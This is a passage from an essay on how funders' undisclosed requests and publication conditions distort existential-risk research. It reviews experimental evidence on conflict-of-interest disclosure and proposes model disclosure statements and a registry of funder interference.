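| Pessimistic papers withheld | Pessimistic papers written | True share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 5 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 53% |

A careful reader weighs arguments instead of counting papers, but she can only weigh the arguments she sees, so the first premise may still apply to her. If nobody has published an objection, she may also assume that specialists thought of it and found it weak. In the example, four of the five pessimistic papers are missing, and the best of the five may be among them.

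The third premise also needs qualifying. If the adviser learned about the condition but not how strictly institutes applied it, she couldn't calculate the 36%. She would still know that 10% was probably too low, and that she should look for unpublished work or ask researchers privately.

Hidden conditions also hurt researchers who work under none. If the adviser thinks there is a one in four chance that institutes withheld 80% of the pessimistic papers, her best estimate is about 16% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 36%), which is too low if they withheld the papers and too high if they didn't. Researchers in an honest field therefore have their own reason to want disclosure, because readers who have heard of hidden conditions elsewhere will discount their papers too.

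### Reasons to restrict a text and reasons to hide the restriction

The fourth premise, the moral one, faces several objections. Some are good reasons to restrict what an author publishes, but few are good reasons to keep the restriction secret.

**Funders may speak and choose freely.** A funder can back one side of a question and stop paying for work it thinks is bad. Nobody expects an animal charity to pay researchers who think animals don't matter. This freedom justifies many restrictions, but not hiding them. Readers of the animal charity's reports can allow for its outlook because they know about it.

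Privacy for ordinary feedback is easier to defend. If every remark on a draft became public, grant investigators would stop pointing out mistakes. A sensible rule would exempt factual corrections and comments on clarity, but require disclosure of any preference the funder expressed about the conclusions, emphasis, title or timing, or about whether to publish at all. Some cases will be borderline, because a funder who dislikes a conclusion may sincerely think the argument for it is bad.

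**Some requests prevent harm.** A funder might fear that a violent reader would act on a badly phrased argument. If the danger is plausible and the request is narrow, the author may be right to agree. But an institute can usually disclose that it avoids certain language for fear of encouraging violence, without the disclosure itself adding to that risk.

**The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure can spread an information hazard.** Suppose a paper on engineered pandemics carries the note "At our funder's request, we removed a method for making the virus spread more easily." A malicious reader would learn that the method exists, that experts think it might work, and who knows about it. Even a vaguer note, such as "We removed something from section 3," could help that reader.

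The institute can deal with most of this by printing the same notice on every paper in the programme, whether or not anything was removed, and publishing the total number of affected papers each year. If it reported removals from 3 of 40 papers, readers would know that any one paper had about a 7.5% chance of being affected, but a malicious reader wouldn't know which three to study. This works less well if only four of the 40 papers concern pathogens, since anyone could guess where the removals were. In that case, the institute could combine its totals with other institutes' or report them after several years.

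In rare cases, even a general notice might reveal too much, for instance by showing that an institute had a secret programme on a particular weapon. That would justify hiding the restriction from readers for a time, but someone independent of the funder should still check that the removed material was hazardous.

**Rival groups may need to talk in private.** People who disagree about the value of the future may want to agree on how to write about each other's views. A public offer is hard to withdraw, and each side's own supporters can see it as surrender. This is a good reason to keep the talks private, but it no longer applies to the terms once authors are expected to follow them. EAF, for example, showed its 2019 guidelines to authors for months before publishing them. Some deals might collapse if their terms became public. That would be a real loss, but it may also mean that people affected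 by the deal would have had a reasonable objection to it.

### What current norms would reveal

A funder's investigator could phone an institute's director and ask for a milder title and less emphasis on one argument, even if the grant agreement doesn't limit publication. If the director passes the suggestions on as her own and the author accepts them, readers may not learn that they came from the funder.

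Medicine has the most demanding rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets standards that many journals follow. According to the version of its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* before a January 2026 update, authors should name their sponsors and explain any role the sponsors had in the design, analysis or writing. They should also report any restrictions on submitting the work. If there was no such involvement or restriction, they should say so. Deliberately failing to report a relationship that the disclosure form covers counts as misconduct.

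The wording applies to non-profit sponsors as well as companies. It advises authors against agreements that interfere with their freedom to publish, and lets journals demand to see the agreements in confidence. The Council of Science Editors' *2.4 Sponsor Roles and Responsibilities* also says that authors should be free to choose the journal, whatever their relationship with the sponsor. The ICMJE has since changed its guidance on sponsor agreements (ICMJE, 2026).

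An author who knew about the phone call should probably report it as part of the funder's role in the writing. But the author in the example doesn't know about it, and the director isn't an author. Under ICMJE's rules, the author would disclose the call only after asking the director the right question.

In its January 2026 annotations, ICMJE added that authors should not list funding sources that did not contribute to the work, because this would be misleading. The funding statement could therefore omit a funder that gives general support to an author's institute. ICMJE's separate disclosure form should reveal some of these funders, since authors use it to report all support for the manuscript, without a time limit, and other grants and contracts from the past 36 months.

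Most writing on existential risk appears elsewhere, under looser and more varied norms:

| Where the work appears | What readers would probably learn about the phone call |
|---|---|
| Medical journal | The funder's name, and the request if the author knew of it and reported it |
| Philosophy journal | Perhaps the funder's name, in a note of thanks or a standard declaration |
| Forum post | Whatever the author volunteers |
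| Think-tank report | Often the institute's main funders, perhaps on a separate page |
| Funder's grant page | The amount and purpose of the grant, and possibly the funder's general wishes |

Disclosure rules at philosophy journals vary by publisher. Some require authors to declare funding and competing interests, but an author can usually do this without describing any conversation about a draft. On a forum, authors decide for themselves what to disclose. Cremer chose to write a post about the reactions to "Democratising Risk", and it revealed far more about pressure than any standard form would have.

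Think-tank reports can be very good or very bad at disclosure. METR has stated at the top of some reports that the developer had to approve the text. Another institute could publish a report whose only disclosure is a logo on the back cover.

Funders sometimes explain on a grant page what they hope for. Open Philanthropy mentioned careful communication on the page about its 2019 grant to EAF, but left out the guidelines. But funders usually write these pages soon after making a grant, so a page can't cover a request made two years later unless someone updates it.

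Even the funder's name can be hard to find. The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public evaluations of research, tried to identify the funders of the more than 50 papers it had chosen. It found 46 funders, but many projects listed none. In some cases the money had arrived indirectly, and universities often paid for the researchers' time. A project that lists no funder may therefore not be hiding one, but Buckley also reports that some funders refuse to be acknowledged.

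### How disclosure can backfire

Experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argued that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate more, and that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict.

Cain's doctoral dissertation describes what appears to be the same experiment. It involved 147 students and six jars of coins, each jar worth between $10 and $30. Advisers examined a jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators read the advice, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one group with this conflict of interest, estimators saw a bold note under the advice explaining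 how the adviser was paid.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Error in guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the note was present, advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00. Estimators trusted the advice less, and the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by about $2.50, too little to offset the advisers' increase. The estimators made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

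Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may expect to be ignored and exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about exaggerating once the other person has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. An author who has declared a funder's involvement might similarly feel free to go along with the funder's next request.

In the coin experiment, students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to move their guesses closer to the truth. A later experiment with house prices was designed to avoid this problem. FORRT's catalogue of replications covers the later experiment under the title *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. It lists one replication, by Sah in 2019, and records it as successful. Like the original, Sah's study found that disclosure made advisers more biased but had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. The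 evidence that disclosure biases advisers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

#### When people can refuse the conflict

In those experiments, the advisers couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether that mattered. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, and the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. The advised person won $5 for guessing within 10 dots of the right number, and the adviser could win $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead.

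| | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict unavoidable:** average exaggeration | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| People who guessed correctly | 27.5% | 13% |
| **Conflict avoidable:** advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| People who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure backfired in the first experiment. It helped in the second because half as many advisers accepted the conflict of interest when they knew they would have to disclose it. In a third experiment, 39% accepted it without disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary, and 16% when it was compulsory. Voluntary disclosure may have worked because advisers knew that the other person would be told if they chose not to disclose.

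Some conflicts of interest in existential risk research are easier to avoid than others. An institute with one large funder can't easily avoid depending on it, so declaring the money may do little to improve its papers. But the funder can choose not to ask for a milder title, and the author can refuse. If the experiments are a good guide, disclosing funders' requests for changes should do more good than disclosing money alone, mainly because funders would make fewer requests.

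Findings about dots may not carry over to philosophy papers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, criticise several experiments that found disclosure helped, on the grounds that the advisers were obviously lying. (Cain co-wrote the original studies, so he isn't a neutral judge of their critics.) In medicine, they argue, most bias is unintentional, and a biased adviser can plausibly believe her own advice. Likewise, an author who cuts an argument after a call from a funder may sincerely think the paper is better for it. Cain and Banker also worry that people who rely on disclosure will make less effort to remove the conflicts themselves.

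Other laboratory results seem less relevant. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who trusted an adviser less after disclosure could still feel more pressure to follow the advice. This pressure should be weak for readers of a paper, who can privately disbelieve it without offending its author. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Researchers compete for readers, but readers can't prefer authors with fewer hidden conditions unless they know which authors those are.

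#### How readers respond

Readers may ignore a disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised trial in which Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of an abstract. The average rating was 4.64 among those who saw a note about industry funding and 4.76 among those who did not, a difference that could easily have been chance. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on French general practitioners' confidence either.

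Other studies have found substantial effects. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) found that clinicians rated a fictional antidepressant study 31% less credible when the lead researcher had several declared conflicts. Earlier experiments summarised in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* also found that disclosing industry funding lowered readers' trust. The findings may differ because a short funding note is easier to overlook than several serious conflicts.

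Even readers who notice a warning may not adjust enough. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the person who supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

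This weakens the third premise of the argument against hidden conditions, because some readers who know about a condition will still be misled. It is a reason to tell readers specifically what changed and to avoid unnecessary conditions. It is a weak reason for secrecy, since readers who don't know about a condition can't adjust for it.

### A model statement

A useful statement should describe the money, any requests, who reviewed drafts, and what changed. For an ordinary paper it might read:

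> The Example Foundation gave our institute $900,000 for 2025–27, which is about 60% of our income and paid for the author's time. We have applied for renewal and expect a decision in March 2027. The grant agreement does not limit what we publish. The foundation's grant investigator read a draft in May 2026. She asked our director by phone for a milder title and less emphasis on the argument in section 4. She did not mention the grant. We changed the title because of her request but left section 4 as it was. We also followed our institute's writing guidelines, which are on our website and which we discussed with the foundation. The author and the director have checked this statement.

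The statement includes the renewal date because pressure on an author is probably greatest just before a renewal decision. The director has to check the statement because she may know about a call that the author doesn't. The sentence about guidelines covers arrangements that affect many papers at once, because people might not think of these as requests about any particular paper.

Most papers would need only a short version:

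> The Example Foundation paid for this work. As far as the author and our director know, nobody at the foundation saw a draft or expressed a wish about its content, title or timing.

Authors should print this statement even when they have nothing to report, because readers could learn almost nothing from silence in the drug trials that Kasenda and colleagues studied. If most existential risk papers carried a statement, a paper without one would stand out, much like the advisers who chose to say nothing in Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment.

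For sensitive work, the institute could replace the details with a standard notice:

> Every paper in our biosecurity programme carries this notice. A reviewer who takes no money from our funders checks each paper for information that could help someone cause mass harm, and may remove that information. Funders may suggest removals, but the reviewer decides. The reviewer has seen our funders' messages about this paper and confirms that we did not remove anything just because a funder disliked it. Each January we publish the number of papers from which we removed material.

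Readers then know that something may be missing, and have some assurance that any omission isn't a criticism of the funder. That assurance depends on the reviewer's independence, so the institute should name her unless doing so would endanger her.

Authors can't make any of these statements if their contract prohibits it. In the FrontierMath case, a contract delayed the disclosure of who had paid. Every grant agreement should therefore say that the grantee may disclose any request the funder makes about a publication. The funder should also require its staff to log these requests and should publish the yearly total on its website, so that outsiders can compare it with the grantees' statements. Coefficient Giving's public conflict-of-interest policy doesn't mention such a log.

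The statements would miss anticipatory self-censorship, because an author who fears a funder is unlikely to disclose that she dropped an argument out of fear. The statements also rely on honesty, although a false statement is riskier than saying nothing, since an email could later contradict it.

### A registry of funder interference

Individual disclosure statements don't show patterns, and a researcher under pressure from a funder may prefer to report the pressure outside her own paper. Buckley proposes national registries of cases in which a funder interfered with publication. A researcher would start the process, the university's grants and legal offices would check the facts, and a senior officer would file the case with supporting documents. Governments could make reporting compulsory. Other research organisations could look up a funder before applying to it, and the entries would be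 analysed every year.

The registry would record what funders did, which the wording of a grant agreement can't show. Buckley also thinks a registry is more realistic than getting universities to refuse money that comes with publication restrictions. In his experience, most funders won't change even minor terms, because they have plenty of other applicants. His article is a commentary based on half a century of work in universities and government, and he doesn't test the idea.

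Buckley suggests closing the registry to the public to prevent political abuse. A closed registry would help applicants but not readers of a paper. A rule for universities would also not cover the many existential risk institutes that are private nonprofits. An independent body could run a voluntary registry for the field and publish yearly totals for each funder.

Readers would need to compare each funder's reports with the number of grants it made. A funder with 10 reports from 200 grants has a better record than one with 3 reports from 20. A more serious problem is that some grantees would be afraid to report interference. For example, two funders might make the same number of grants. The first interferes 20 times and doesn't punish complaints, so half of the affected grantees report it. The second interferes 50 times and has a reputation for holding grudges, so only a tenth do. The registry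 would show ten cases for the first funder and five for the second, even though the second interfered more often.

One remedy is to keep each report of interference sealed until someone else reports the same funder, so that nobody has to accuse a funder alone. If six grantees have experienced interference and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, there is a 58% chance that at least two will. If knowing they wouldn't be alone raised each grantee's chance of reporting to 50%, the chance of at least two reports would be 89%. Requiring three reports would protect people better, but would lower those chances to 26% and 66%.

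The people running the registry should ask for drafts and messages, check that two reports don't describe the same event, and give the funder a chance to reply before publishing anything. They should also accept reports from grantees who refused a request and kept their funding, because those cases are the best evidence that a funder's requests are optional.
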